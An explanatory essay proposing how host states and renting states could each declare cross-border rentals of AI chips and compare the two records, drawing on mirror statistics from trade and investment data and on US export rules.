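# Mirror statistics for AI compute: comparing what host states and renting states declare

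## What mirror statistics are and why rented AI compute would be declared twice

Mirror statistics are two independent records of the same flow, one from each side, that are compared with each other. The flow is usually trade in goods between two states. The exporting state and the importing state each record it, and in principle the two amounts are equal. Trade statisticians call any difference an asymmetry, though "discrepancy" is plainer and also applies to flows other than trade. International organisations use mirror statistics to look for errors in a state's trade figures and to estimate the trade of states that publish no figures.

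The same method might help check declarations about AI compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Firms can rent compute from a data centre in another country, and a future agreement that limits or tracks each state's compute could require both the host state and the renter's state to declare the rental. No such pair of declarations exists yet, so the application to compute is hypothetical and its numerical examples are invented. The practice in trade and investment statistics is old and well documented.

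### Two records of one shipment

When a Canadian firm sells car parts to a Mexican one, Canada's statistical office records an export, with a value, a product code, a date and a country of destination. Mexico's office records an import, with its own value, code and date, and a country of origin. This is unusual in official statistics. Many fields rely on one observer at a time, such as a national office running a survey, while several countries usually record the same trade flow, as the UN statisticians Muryawan, Nyirongo and colleagues point out in *Reflecting Methodological Causes of Bilateral Asymmetry*. In one of their examples, Mexico recorded imports of $10.0 billion from Canada in 2014, while Canada recorded exports of $5.1 billion to Mexico, largely because Canada recorded goods sold through the United States under another destination.

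A second record is useful because two offices work under different pressures and are unlikely to make the same mistake, so an error in one set of books shows up as a gap between the two. The comparison can also support a state's figures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* examines the $184 billion difference between China's customs and balance-of-payments figures. If Chinese exporters had inflated their customs declarations to collect tax refunds, China's export records should be well above its partners' import records, which the refunds give no reason to inflate. The cumulative mirror gap for 2018 to 2024 was only 1.3 percent, too small for fraud on the scale needed to explain the difference.

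It is harder to tell which of two conflicting records to believe. According to the Council's article, the incentives on each side usually make this clear. The political scientists Linsi, Burgoon and Mügge (2020), in *Trade data defects and their implications for statistical inference*, are more doubtful. Researchers usually prefer import figures, reasoning that customs offices watch imports closely to collect duties, but the importer pays the duty and so has the stronger reason to misstate the value. In their view, neither side's figures are always better.

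Agreement between two records is also weak evidence if one derives from the other, which is common in published trade data. Linsi and colleagues examined an International Monetary Fund (IMF) database of some 1.34 million bilateral flows. About 808,000 had two entries, but states had recorded both independently for only about 519,000. For the rest of the 808,000, the IMF had estimated one entry from the partner's.

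The IMF has good reasons for doing this. Its database, long known as the Direction of Trade Statistics and now published as the IMF's *International Trade in Goods (by partner country) (IMTS)*, is meant to cover the whole world, and some states report late or never. Marini, Dippelsman and Stanger (2018), in *New Estimates for Direction of Trade Statistics*, explain how the IMF fills the holes. Where a state has reported before but a month is missing, the IMF takes the change in the partner's figure and applies it to the state's own last figure:

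estimate for this month = own figure last month × (partner's figure this month ÷ partner's figure last month)

If the partner's record rises by 5 percent, so does the estimate. The calculation uses the percentage change in the partner's record rather than its level, so a standing discrepancy between the two states does not cause a sudden jump in the series. Where a state has never reported, the IMF has to use the partner's level too, with a correction of 6 percent for freight and insurance. Of the 210 economies in the database at the time, 20 had data drawn entirely from partners' figures. Where both states do report, the IMF publishes both records as it receives them, without reconciling them.

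The IMF also compares records of foreign direct investment, i.e. stakes that give an investor in one economy lasting influence over a firm in another. Each participating economy reports the positions that foreigners hold in it and the positions it holds abroad. Mirror tables then show each economy's data beside the data from its counterparts (DBnomics, *Coordinated Direct Investment Survey (CDIS)*). According to the IMF's *Direct Investment Positions by Counterpart Economy (formerly CDIS)*, the tables give some insight into economies that do not take part and help to verify the figures of those that do. *Direct Investment Positions by Counterpart Economy* (Bani Hani, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 economies supplied data for the end of 2024. In one respect, direct investment is a closer precedent for compute than trade in goods is, because investment positions do not pass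 through customs and a state learns of them only by asking the parties.

Both uses would carry over to an agreement on compute. If a state declined to declare its rentals, its partners' declarations would still give an estimate of them. But that estimate would match the partners' records because it was taken from them, so the match should not count as confirmation.

### How far the two records disagree

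Anyone who expects honest records to match within a percent or two will find the trade data sobering. Linsi and colleagues measured the discrepancy for each pair of states in each year as the absolute difference between the two records divided by their sum:

discrepancy = |record A − record B| ÷ (record A + record B)

The measure runs from zero, when the records are identical, to 100 percent, when one side has recorded nothing. Across the full sample, from 1950 to 2014, the mean was 34.5 percent and the median 23.6 percent. Dividing by the sum of the two records makes the gaps look smaller than they are. At 23.6 percent the larger record is about 1.6 times the smaller, and at 34.5 percent it is slightly more than twice as large.

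These figures come from a 2020 draft. The published study, *The Problem with Trade Measurement in International Relations* (2023), also finds that discrepancies tend to be large and widespread.

Inexperienced statistical offices explain only part of the discrepancy. Among pairs of states with unbroken records since 1950, the mean discrepancy was still 29.9 percent and the median 19.1 percent. In the full sample, the mean rose from 24.9 percent in the 1950s to 37.1 percent in the 2000s, but among the pairs with unbroken records it rose only from 29.9 to 31.5 percent, so much of the rise probably reflects new entrants. Records also differ between neighbours with well-equipped statistical offices. Between 1995 and 2014, German and Dutch records of Dutch exports to Germany differed on average by more than 20 percent of the import value. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) puts the 2024 gap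 between US semiconductor exports to Mexico and Mexican semiconductor imports from the United States at about $10.2 billion.

The two records of a trade flow differ more, in relative terms, when the flow is small. On a logarithmic scale, they correlate at 0.94 over the whole sample but at only 0.34 among the smallest flows, which make up 58 percent of the observations. The same problem would presumably affect a state that rents a modest number of chips in each of many countries. The errors also do not reliably cancel when a state's trade with all its partners is added up. The difference between a state's own trade totals and the totals from its partners' records averaged 7.6 percent of its gross domestic product, with a median of 3.1 percent. The causes are various and mostly innocent, but even the fullest statistical model in the draft, with a separate term for every pair of states and every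 year, accounts for less than half of the variation.

### Renting chips across a border

In a compute rental, a customer pays to use AI chips that stay in the provider's data centre, sending programs and data over a network and receiving the results. The chips' owner, the data centre and the customer may each be in a different state. For example, Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

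The host state is the state where the rented chips are located, regardless of who owns them. The renting state is the state to which an agreement assigns the customer. This assignment is simple for a firm with one office, but much harder for a subsidiary whose parent company is in another state.

The natural unit for a rental is the chip-hour, one AI chip for one hour, but it can measure either the time chips are available or the time they are used. A customer who reserves 1,000 chips for 30 days has 720,000 available chip-hours. If the chips are in use 60 percent of the time, the customer uses 432,000 chip-hours. If the host state declared available chip-hours and the renting state declared used chip-hours, their figures would differ greatly even if neither had made a mistake, so states have to specify which they are declaring.

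Rentals become a diplomatic problem once states agree to limit or track compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most far-reaching agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these rules, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines a narrower obligation for each state to notify an international organisation of the advanced AI chips on its territory, with their locations, specifications and unique identifiers.

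There is little sign that governments will soon agree to anything like this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing, and President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development in September 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

In an invented example, an agreement caps each state at 75,000 chips. State H has 100,000 chips on its territory and rents 30,000 of them to firms from state R. State R has 50,000 chips on its own territory. The agreement could count chips toward the cap of the state where they are located or of the state whose firms use them. If it does not specify which, each state may choose for itself.

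| H counts by | R counts by | H's account | R's account | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| location | location | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| user | user | 70,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| location | user | 100,000 | 80,000 | 180,000 |
| user | location | 70,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 |

There are 150,000 chips in all. If both states count by location, H is over the cap and R is under it. If both count by user, R is over and H is under. If they use different rules, the rented chips are counted either for both states or for neither, and in the latter case both states appear to comply. Counting only by location avoids that confusion, but a state at its limit could then evade the cap by renting more chips abroad.

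Whichever rule the agreement adopts, both states can file a record of the rental. H would collect figures from the data centres on its territory and declare how many chip-hours R's firms had available there. R would collect figures from its own firms and declare how many chip-hours they rented in H. These two declarations form a mirror pair, like an export record and an import record. The pair is most informative when the two states' interests conflict. If rented chips count towards the user's state, H reduces its own total by declaring every rental, while R would rather leave some out. The second record is less informative when the two governments are close partners or both want to keep a customer's name secret.

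In the example, 30,000 chips over a 90-day quarter provide 64.8 million chip-hours. If H declares that amount and R declares only 54 million, the discrepancy is 9.1 percent on the scale of Linsi and colleagues, far below the median for trade. Yet the gap equals 5,000 chips running for the whole quarter. Their total computation is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the seconds they run, a formula that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend for auditing cloud providers in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, these chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly fifteen times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run. Compute declarations would need to be considerably better than trade statistics to help enforce such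 a limit.

Mirror statistics for rented compute would be harder to compile and check than those for goods. Only data crosses the border, and no customs office sees the transaction. Ordinary services already have this problem. Marini and colleagues leave extending the IMF's trade database to services for later because the database depends on the detail in customs declarations, and services have no equivalent source. Rented capacity also changes hands faster than cargo arrives. Almost all seaborne trade arrives within a month of departure, whereas a provider can reassign a block of chips to another customer within hours, and a quarterly total may hide dozens of such changes. Finally, an inspector who doubts a shipment may still find the goods in a warehouse, but computation leaves only logs and invoices, most of them held by the parties to the rental.

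Compute also has some advantages over traded goods. The chips stay where they are, so inspectors can check the host's total against a physical count. And if both states declare chip-hours, their figures avoid the gap that freight and insurance costs create between import and export values.

Secrecy may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declarations of compute ownership, which contain information about data centres, from declarations of compute use, which would expose model weights and algorithms, a laboratory's most valuable property. A rental declaration as described above would list who rented how much capacity and when, but not what they ran on it. It would be more sensitive than an inventory of chips, because providers guard their customer lists, but much less sensitive than an account of the work itself.

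### How far the idea has got

Several authors have proposed something like one of the two declarations. On the provider's side, Avellar and Grunewald describe audits in which a cloud company compiles allocation logs and billing records for each customer, converts them into FLOP and checks the result against the hours it billed. The company would then report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to an accredited auditor. Because a customer could spread its work over several providers, they suggest that providers share information to catch this. Their audit has no matching record of quantities from the customer or the customer's government. The remote-access rule that the Bureau issued in November 2026 also lacks one. Tang reports that it obliges overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries to identify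 their end users.

On the user's side, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a database in which a company logs the chip-hours used by every workload. A renting state could use such records for its declaration, although the proposal is about companies and doesn't cover national accounts. Baker's chip accounts do operate between states, but each state reports the chips on its own territory.

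No treaty or registry collects both declarations, and no published proposal appears to compare a host state's record of rentals with a renting state's record of the same rentals. Anyone designing such a check would have to draw on precedents, namely the mirror tables of trade and investment statistics and the declarations that states already file on chemicals and nuclear material. The investment tables are probably the closest in form, but the investments they record are not capped, so a state that under-reports its investments abroad does not evade a limit by doing so.

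## Defining what each state must declare

A host state and a renting state can compare their declarations only if both define rentals the same way. They must agree on the unit, which state the customer belongs to, how to treat resellers, the minimum size of rental that counts, and the period.

A hypothetical rental shows how much the choices matter. A Singapore-registered company owned by a Chinese firm rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre from 1 January to 31 March 2027. The chips are out of service for 2 percent of that time, and the company runs programs on them for 60 percent of the remaining hours. The engineers who submit those programs work in Japan.

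### The unit

The simplest unit is the number of chips the customer has reserved. The states could also declare chip-hours, available or used. Because chips differ greatly in speed, they could weight either figure by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of these operations. Chip makers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips usually work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same rating for either length. If the ratings differ, the highest one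 counts. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 989 × 8 = 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips.

The same rental then produces five quite different entries:

| Unit | Calculation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | from the contract | 1,000 |
| Aggregate TPP reserved | 1,000 × 15,824 | 15,824,000 |
| Chip-hours available | 1,000 × 2,160 hours × 0.98 | 2,116,800 |
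| Chip-hours used | 2,116,800 × 0.60 | 1,270,080 |
| TPP-hours available | 2,116,800 × 15,824 | about 33.5 billion |

If one state declared available chip-hours and the other used chip-hours, the discrepancy here would be 25 percent on the scale of Linsi and colleagues.

A count of reserved chips is the easiest figure to check, because it is in the contract and inspectors can compare it with the machines in the building. But it leaves out duration, so a customer with 1,000 chips for one day would have the same entry as one with 1,000 chips for the whole quarter.

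Used chip-hours come closest to measuring the computation that took place, but "used" has no single meaning. Two monitoring systems can differ on how to count a chip that is assigned to a program waiting for data, or one that is working at a tenth of its speed. A customer near a limit would also have a reason to understate its use, and an outsider would need detailed logs to prove it wrong.

Available chip-hours avoid most of this. They are the hours in which a chip is in working order and set aside for the customer, whether or not the customer runs anything on it, and both parties can derive them from the contract and the invoices. For customers who pay by the hour without a reservation, the billed hours can count as available. The unit overstates the computation of a customer who books chips and leaves them idle. This is tolerable for an agreement that aims to prevent secret training runs,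 since what matters is how much a customer could have computed.

Chip-hours of any kind don't reflect how fast a chip is. The A100, the generation before the H100, has a TPP of 4,992, so 1,000 A100s provide as many chip-hours as 1,000 H100s but less than a third of the computing power. Weighting by TPP corrects for this only roughly, because TPP is a theoretical peak and doesn't include memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory, which makes it better at running large models. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased licensing for chips such as the H200 in January 2026, it set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP limit of 21,000.

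States should probably declare the chip model and the available chip-hours, and leave the weighting to a table of ratings agreed in advance. Each state would then report only what it has observed, and both would convert their figures in the same way. If states later agreed on a better measure than TPP, they could recalculate the old declarations. The table would also have to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for instance, join two pieces of silicon in one package, so a state that counted pieces would declare twice as many chips as one that counted packages.

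### The US remote-access rule

US export law has the closest existing legal definition of a rental that matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to firms from China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", in line with an executive order.

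Strictly speaking, the rule controls chips rather than rentals. In 2009 the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre serving such customers above a certain volume. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

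The volume threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, either at one data centre or across "linked data centres", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several linked data centres.

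At a rating of 15,824 TPP per chip, 758 H100s fall just short of the 12 million TPP threshold and 759 exceed it. But multiplying Nvidia's rounded figure of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second by 8 gives a rating of 15,832, which puts 758 chips over the threshold. A slower version of the H100, made for standard expansion slots, is rated at only about 12,100, so it takes 992 of them to exceed the threshold. The newer B200 is rated at about 36,000, so it takes 334. Two states that applied such a threshold without a common table of chip ratings could disagree about whether a rental had to be declared.

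An installation of 758 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies, but at the peak speed and utilisation assumed earlier, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit that Scher and colleagues suggest for training runs, in about 38 days. TPP measures speed, so a threshold in TPP alone does not limit how long a customer just below it can compute.

The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau's reason is that these do not pose the same threat to national security. Data centres that already served the affected customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they face future export restrictions.

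The rule also requires regular reports as a condition of one exemption. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips go to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exempt companies must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting. The reports cover chip deliveries, so they might help to check how many chips a host state has, but they don't record who rents them.

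The rule provides vocabulary for paired declarations but little else. It is one state's licensing rule, so a data centre in Malaysia that needs a licence applies to Washington, and neither the Malaysian nor the Chinese government has to declare anything. The rule also produces no record of the many rentals that need no licence.

### Which state the customer belongs to

The agreement needs an attribution rule to decide which state each rental counts toward. The company in the example signed its contract as a Singapore company, its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and its engineers log in from Japan. Depending on the rule, the same 2,116,800 available chip-hours would be attributed to Singapore, China or Japan.

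The simplest approach is to assign the rental to the state where the contracting company is registered, since both parties have the contract and anyone can look up the registration. The IMF's direct investment tables similarly assign each investment to the immediate counterpart, even if that is only a holding company. This is inconvenient for statistics but would seriously weaken a cap, because a Chinese firm could set up a subsidiary in any state with room in its account and sign its rental contracts there.

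Assigning the rental to the state where the ultimate parent has its headquarters closes that route. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* traces American use of this test for advanced chips to November 2023. Exporters must obtain a licence if the receiving firm's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. The parent's state can also obtain the figures more easily because large companies already combine their subsidiaries' accounts with their own.

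The American wording would nevertheless cause double counting in an account. It covers a firm if either the firm or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. That works for licensing, because either condition is reason enough to require a licence. But suppose an American carmaker's subsidiary, with its headquarters in Shanghai, rents chips in Malaysia. If each state's account included every firm that met either condition, the rental would appear in China's account because of the subsidiary's headquarters and in the United States' because of the parent's. The bureau's rule of January 2026 similarly requires applicants to list remote users by their location or by their parent's headquarters. To avoid double counting, an attribution rule has to pick one condition, or at least rank them.

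The agreement also has to define a parent, and joint ventures are the difficult case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tried a purely arithmetical test in its Affiliates Rule, which extends certain export restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more restricted companies. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each hold 30 percent of a Singapore venture and a Singaporean firm holds 40 percent. The venture is Chinese if the agreement adds up shareholdings by state, but Singaporean if it uses the largest single owner.

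Even with a clear definition, the information may be hard to get. Parker Poe (2026) warns that European data-protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may bar firms from obtaining the ownership data that the Affiliates Rule requires, and that no commercial screening tool adds up ownership across the lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has postponed the rule until 10 January 2027. States that signed an agreement on compute could change their own laws to allow the exchange of ownership data, which an American regulator cannot do for them.

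Assigning the rental to the people who log in is hard in practice, although it has some appeal because they are the ones using the chips. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, a team may work in six countries, and much of the work starts on a schedule or at the command of an AI agent, with nobody logged in. The host and the renting state would have to divide the hours among several states and would probably divide them differently. Login records are more useful as evidence in an inquiry than as a basis for accounts.

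For an agreement with caps, the ultimate parent's headquarters therefore seems the best basis for assigning rentals to states, provided that the declaration also names the contracting company and its state. If Malaysia mistakenly assigns the rental to Singapore, the extra entry makes the mistake easy to find. An agreement that only collected statistics would have no limits to evade, so it could reasonably use the contracting company instead and avoid the work of tracing owners.

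### Resellers

Many customers do not deal with the data centre directly. Suppose that the Malaysian data centre rents its 1,000 chips to a reseller in Australia, which rents them to the Singapore company. Each state could name the next link in this chain or the last one. With the ultimate parent as the attribution rule, the declarations would be as follows:

| What the states name | Malaysia | Australia | China |
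|---|---|---|---|
| Next link | 1,000 chips to Australia | 1,000 from Malaysia, 1,000 to China | 1,000 from Australia |
| Last link | 1,000 chips to China | nothing | 1,000 from Malaysia |
| Malaysia the next link, the others the last | 1,000 chips to Australia | nothing | 1,000 from Malaysia |

If every state names the next link, the declarations match, but they add up to 2,000 rented chips when only 1,000 exist, and Australia appears to host chips it does not have. If every state names the last link, the declarations match and the total is right. If some states name the next link and others the last, Malaysia's and China's entries both lack a counterpart, although each state reported the rental accurately by its own rule. Trade in goods has the same problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes how China records imported servers by where they were made, while Taiwan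 records exports by where it ships them.

The argument for naming the next link is practical. Every firm knows whom it has a contract with, but a reseller may refuse to reveal its customers to a data centre that could approach them directly. Resellers may also combine chips from several data centres and move customers between them. But a rule that attributes compute to the final customer cannot work unless someone traces the chain to that customer. The US rule takes this approach by covering indirect as well as direct access to computing power.

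A declaration can include both links, with the hours charged only to the final customer's state. The agreement would then need a default for hours whose final customer nobody has identified. It could charge them to the reseller's state, along with any chips the reseller has booked but not yet rented out. This would give the Australian government a reason to make resellers disclose their customers, because otherwise the hours would remain on Australia's account.

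### Which rentals to declare

Without a minimum size, states would have to declare every rental, even a student's rental of one chip for an afternoon. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets such minimums, exempting small quantities from declaration. For compute, the agreement could apply a threshold to the chip, the contract, the customer or the total between two states. States would need to know which to interpret the number chosen.

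A threshold for individual chips keeps ordinary processors out of the accounts. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, one US control exempts chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 if the maker has not designed or marketed them for data centres. Two governments may well disagree about how a maker has marketed a chip, so a list of named models, updated as new ones appear, would leave less room for dispute.

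A threshold for each contract is easy to apply, because the parties need only read the contract, but a customer who wants 2,000 chips can avoid it by signing four contracts for 500 each. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation that the bureau never enforced and has now rescinded, had a similar threshold for shipments. According to JD Supra, exporters had to give the bureau a certificate from the recipient before any shipment above 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s. A buyer could presumably have stayed below that threshold by splitting an order into smaller shipments.

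Adding up each customer's contracts prevents this kind of splitting, but the host and the renting state may add up different contracts. Suppose the threshold is 12 million TPP and a Chinese firm rents 500 H100s in each of four host states. Each host counts 7.9 million TPP and declares nothing, while China counts 31.6 million and declares all of it. This produces four discrepancies even though no state made a mistake. The agreement can avoid them by applying the threshold to the total that one corporate group rents in one host state, which does not depend on rentals elsewhere.

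The US rule applies its threshold to a data centre or to linked data centres. The bureau's introductory explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", and these phrases alone do not settle whether a data centre must add together its Chinese customers' computing power. A single regulator issuing licences could clarify this in guidance, but if two states file separately, the answer could decide whether a rental appears in one declaration, in both or in neither.

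The broadest option is a threshold for total rentals between two states. If all Chinese rentals in Malaysia together exceeded it, both states would declare every one of them. This would cover 40 unrelated customers with 500 H100s each, who are individually below 12,000,000 TPP but together rent 20,000 chips. However, each state would have to collect data on every small rental to learn whether the threshold applies.

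As a compromise, states could declare each large customer separately and combine all the smaller ones in a single line for each pair of states. The host would still have to count the small rentals, but neither state would have to identify every customer to the other. The combined line would also allow the declared total to be compared with the number of chips installed. Without that line, nobody could tell whether missing chips were in small rentals or in an undeclared large one.

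Exemptions based on purpose, like the American one for recommender systems, work poorly with paired declarations because both states would have to classify the customer's work the same way. The host would also have to ask its customers what they run, which the declaration otherwise leaves private. It would be simpler to declare rentals whatever their purpose and consider any exemption later, when deciding whether a rental counts towards a limit.

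Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Such a company isn't renting, so if declarations covered only paid rentals, a firm could avoid them by buying the chips it had been renting and leaving them where they were. The agreement should therefore treat remote use by a foreign owner as a rental, with the owner as the customer.

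### The period and the filing date

States could declare what customers are renting on a particular day or what they have rented over a period. A figure for one day is simple, but a customer could avoid a count on 31 March by ending its rental on 30 March and resuming on 1 April. Total available chip-hours over the quarter are much harder to manipulate this way.

Both states must count the hours in which the chips were available during the period, rather than the contracts signed or the invoices paid. A customer may sign in December, compute from January to March and pay in April. If the host state counted rentals by signing date and the renting state by payment date, they would record the same rental two quarters apart.

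The definition of a quarter needs to specify a time zone. When 1 January begins in Malaysia, it is eight in the morning on 31 December in California. If a Californian firm's rental of 1,000 chips in Malaysia runs over the New Year and ends later in January, declarations based on local time would put 16,000 available chip-hours in different quarters. That is only 0.7 percent of what 1,000 chips could provide in a quarter, but using a common clock, such as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), easily removes the difference.

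The length of the reporting period should depend on what the agreement is meant to prevent. According to Stan, reports on chip deliveries under the US rule are monthly, while Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report twice a year. Shorter periods reveal problems sooner but create more boundaries between periods, where the two records can diverge. Because 758 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days, a quarterly declaration might arrive well after a prohibited training run had finished. It could still provide evidence of the run, but stopping a run in progress would require monthly figures or some other form of monitoring.

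The two states should file on the same day, for example 45 days after the quarter ends, without seeing each other's figures beforehand, so that neither can copy the other. Corrections should appear as new versions beside the original, because replacing the first figure would erase the discrepancy and the evidence of what caused it.

### A model declaration row

With these choices, one row describes one corporate group's rental of one chip model at one data centre during one quarter. The host state and the renting state fill in the same fields independently. The entries below describe the invented rental, including the Australian reseller.

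| Field | What the state enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filing state and version | The state making the declaration, and whether it is the original or a correction | Malaysia, original |
| Period | First and last day of the quarter, in UTC | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Host state and data centre | The state where the chips are located, and an agreed code for the site | Malaysia, site M-07 |
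| Renting state | The state where the final customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | China |
| Final customer | An agreed code for the corporate group | Group C-112 |
| Contracting company | The group's company that signed the contract, and its state of registration | Company S-31, Singapore |
| Intermediary | Any reseller between the data centre and the final customer, and its state; otherwise "none" | Reseller A-04, Australia |
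| Chip model | The exact version, from the agreed table | H100, fastest version |
| Chips reserved | The highest number set aside for the customer at any one time in the period | 1,000 |
| Chip-hours available | Hours in which the chips were working and set aside for the customer, added up over all chips | 2,116,800 |
| Basis of the figure | Contract, invoices, provider's logs or an estimate | Provider's logs |

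China's row should differ only in the filing state and perhaps the basis of the figure, since China might rely on invoices where Malaysia relies on logs. Neither state enters a TPP figure. Anyone with the agreed table can multiply 1,000 chips by 15,824 TPP each to get 15,824,000 aggregate TPP, which puts the rental above the American threshold.

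## What the host state and the renting state can each know

The host state can usually fill in the chip fields, because the machines are on its territory, but it may learn only the name of a reseller or shell company, not who uses the chips. The renting state has authority over the group that uses the chips but may not know which machines the group rented or where they are.

### Records in the host state

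A host state can estimate the number of chips on its territory from customs and permit records:

chips present = chips at the last count + imports − exports − chips scrapped

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced a permit for American high-performance chips to stop people from moving them on to other countries, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But a permit system records only the movements that people apply for. The same article recounts a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled out of data centres in Southeast Asia. Such chips remain listed in the host's inventory until someone counts the machines.

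Import papers may also count hardware in units other than AI chips. Nvidia sells its GB200 in racks of 36, and each GB200 combines a general-purpose processor with two B200 AI chips. A customs office could truthfully record the same delivery as 500 racks, 18,000 GB200s or 36,000 AI chips.

A site's electricity supply offers a rough check on its declared inventory. Aolani (2026), a cloud company founded in Singapore, expects to have over 48,000 AI chips and more than 100 megawatts of capacity after an expansion in early 2027. That is roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, so a site that draws 20 megawatts but declares 2,000 such chips would need explaining. Company announcements are a poor substitute for a count, however. Aolani gives a combined figure of 22,000 chips for two new sites in Malaysia and the Philippines, so neither government can tell from it how many chips it will host. Xinhua's *Singapore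 firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani has also signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia. At the same ratio, that could power about 240,000 chips, none of which would be running before the second half of 2027.

To learn who rents the chips, the host state has to ask the companies that operate them. These may not be the companies that own the buildings. In a co-location centre the landlord provides space, power and cooling for other firms' servers, and need not know who uses them. The cloud company that owns the servers has the useful records:

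- The contract names the customer, the chip model, the number of chips and the dates. It does not show whether the chips arrived on time or broke down.
- Invoices show what the customer paid for, although a flat monthly fee says little about hours.
- Allocation logs show which chips the provider set aside for whom and when they were out of service, so they are the best source for available chip-hours.

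A customer that rents whole servers often installs its own software to distribute work among them, so the provider may have no reliable record of how busy the chips were. This is another reason to declare available rather than used chip-hours.

The customer's name is the weakest part of the host's record. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Documents that Bloomberg reviewed show that the two companies deal through a Singaporean shell company, which is controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. If Malaysia asked Megaspeed for its customer list, the list might name only the shell company. Malaysia would then need company records from Singapore and the Cayman Islands to attribute the rental to China.

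The United States would have similar trouble as a host. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that when an American company sells chips to a data centre in the United States, even one with a foreign parent, the sale is not an export, so the export-control authorities have no record of it. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably rent chips inside the United States too, but finds much less information about this than about their rentals in Southeast Asia. Washington also gave up one way of tracing owners in August 2026, when the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network stopped requiring US companies to report the people who ultimately own them, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

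### Records in the renting state

A renting state would start with the combined accounts of its own corporate groups, which should let each headquarters work out what the whole group spends on rented chips. Published accounts are rarely that detailed, so an official would have to ask for the contracts and invoices behind them.

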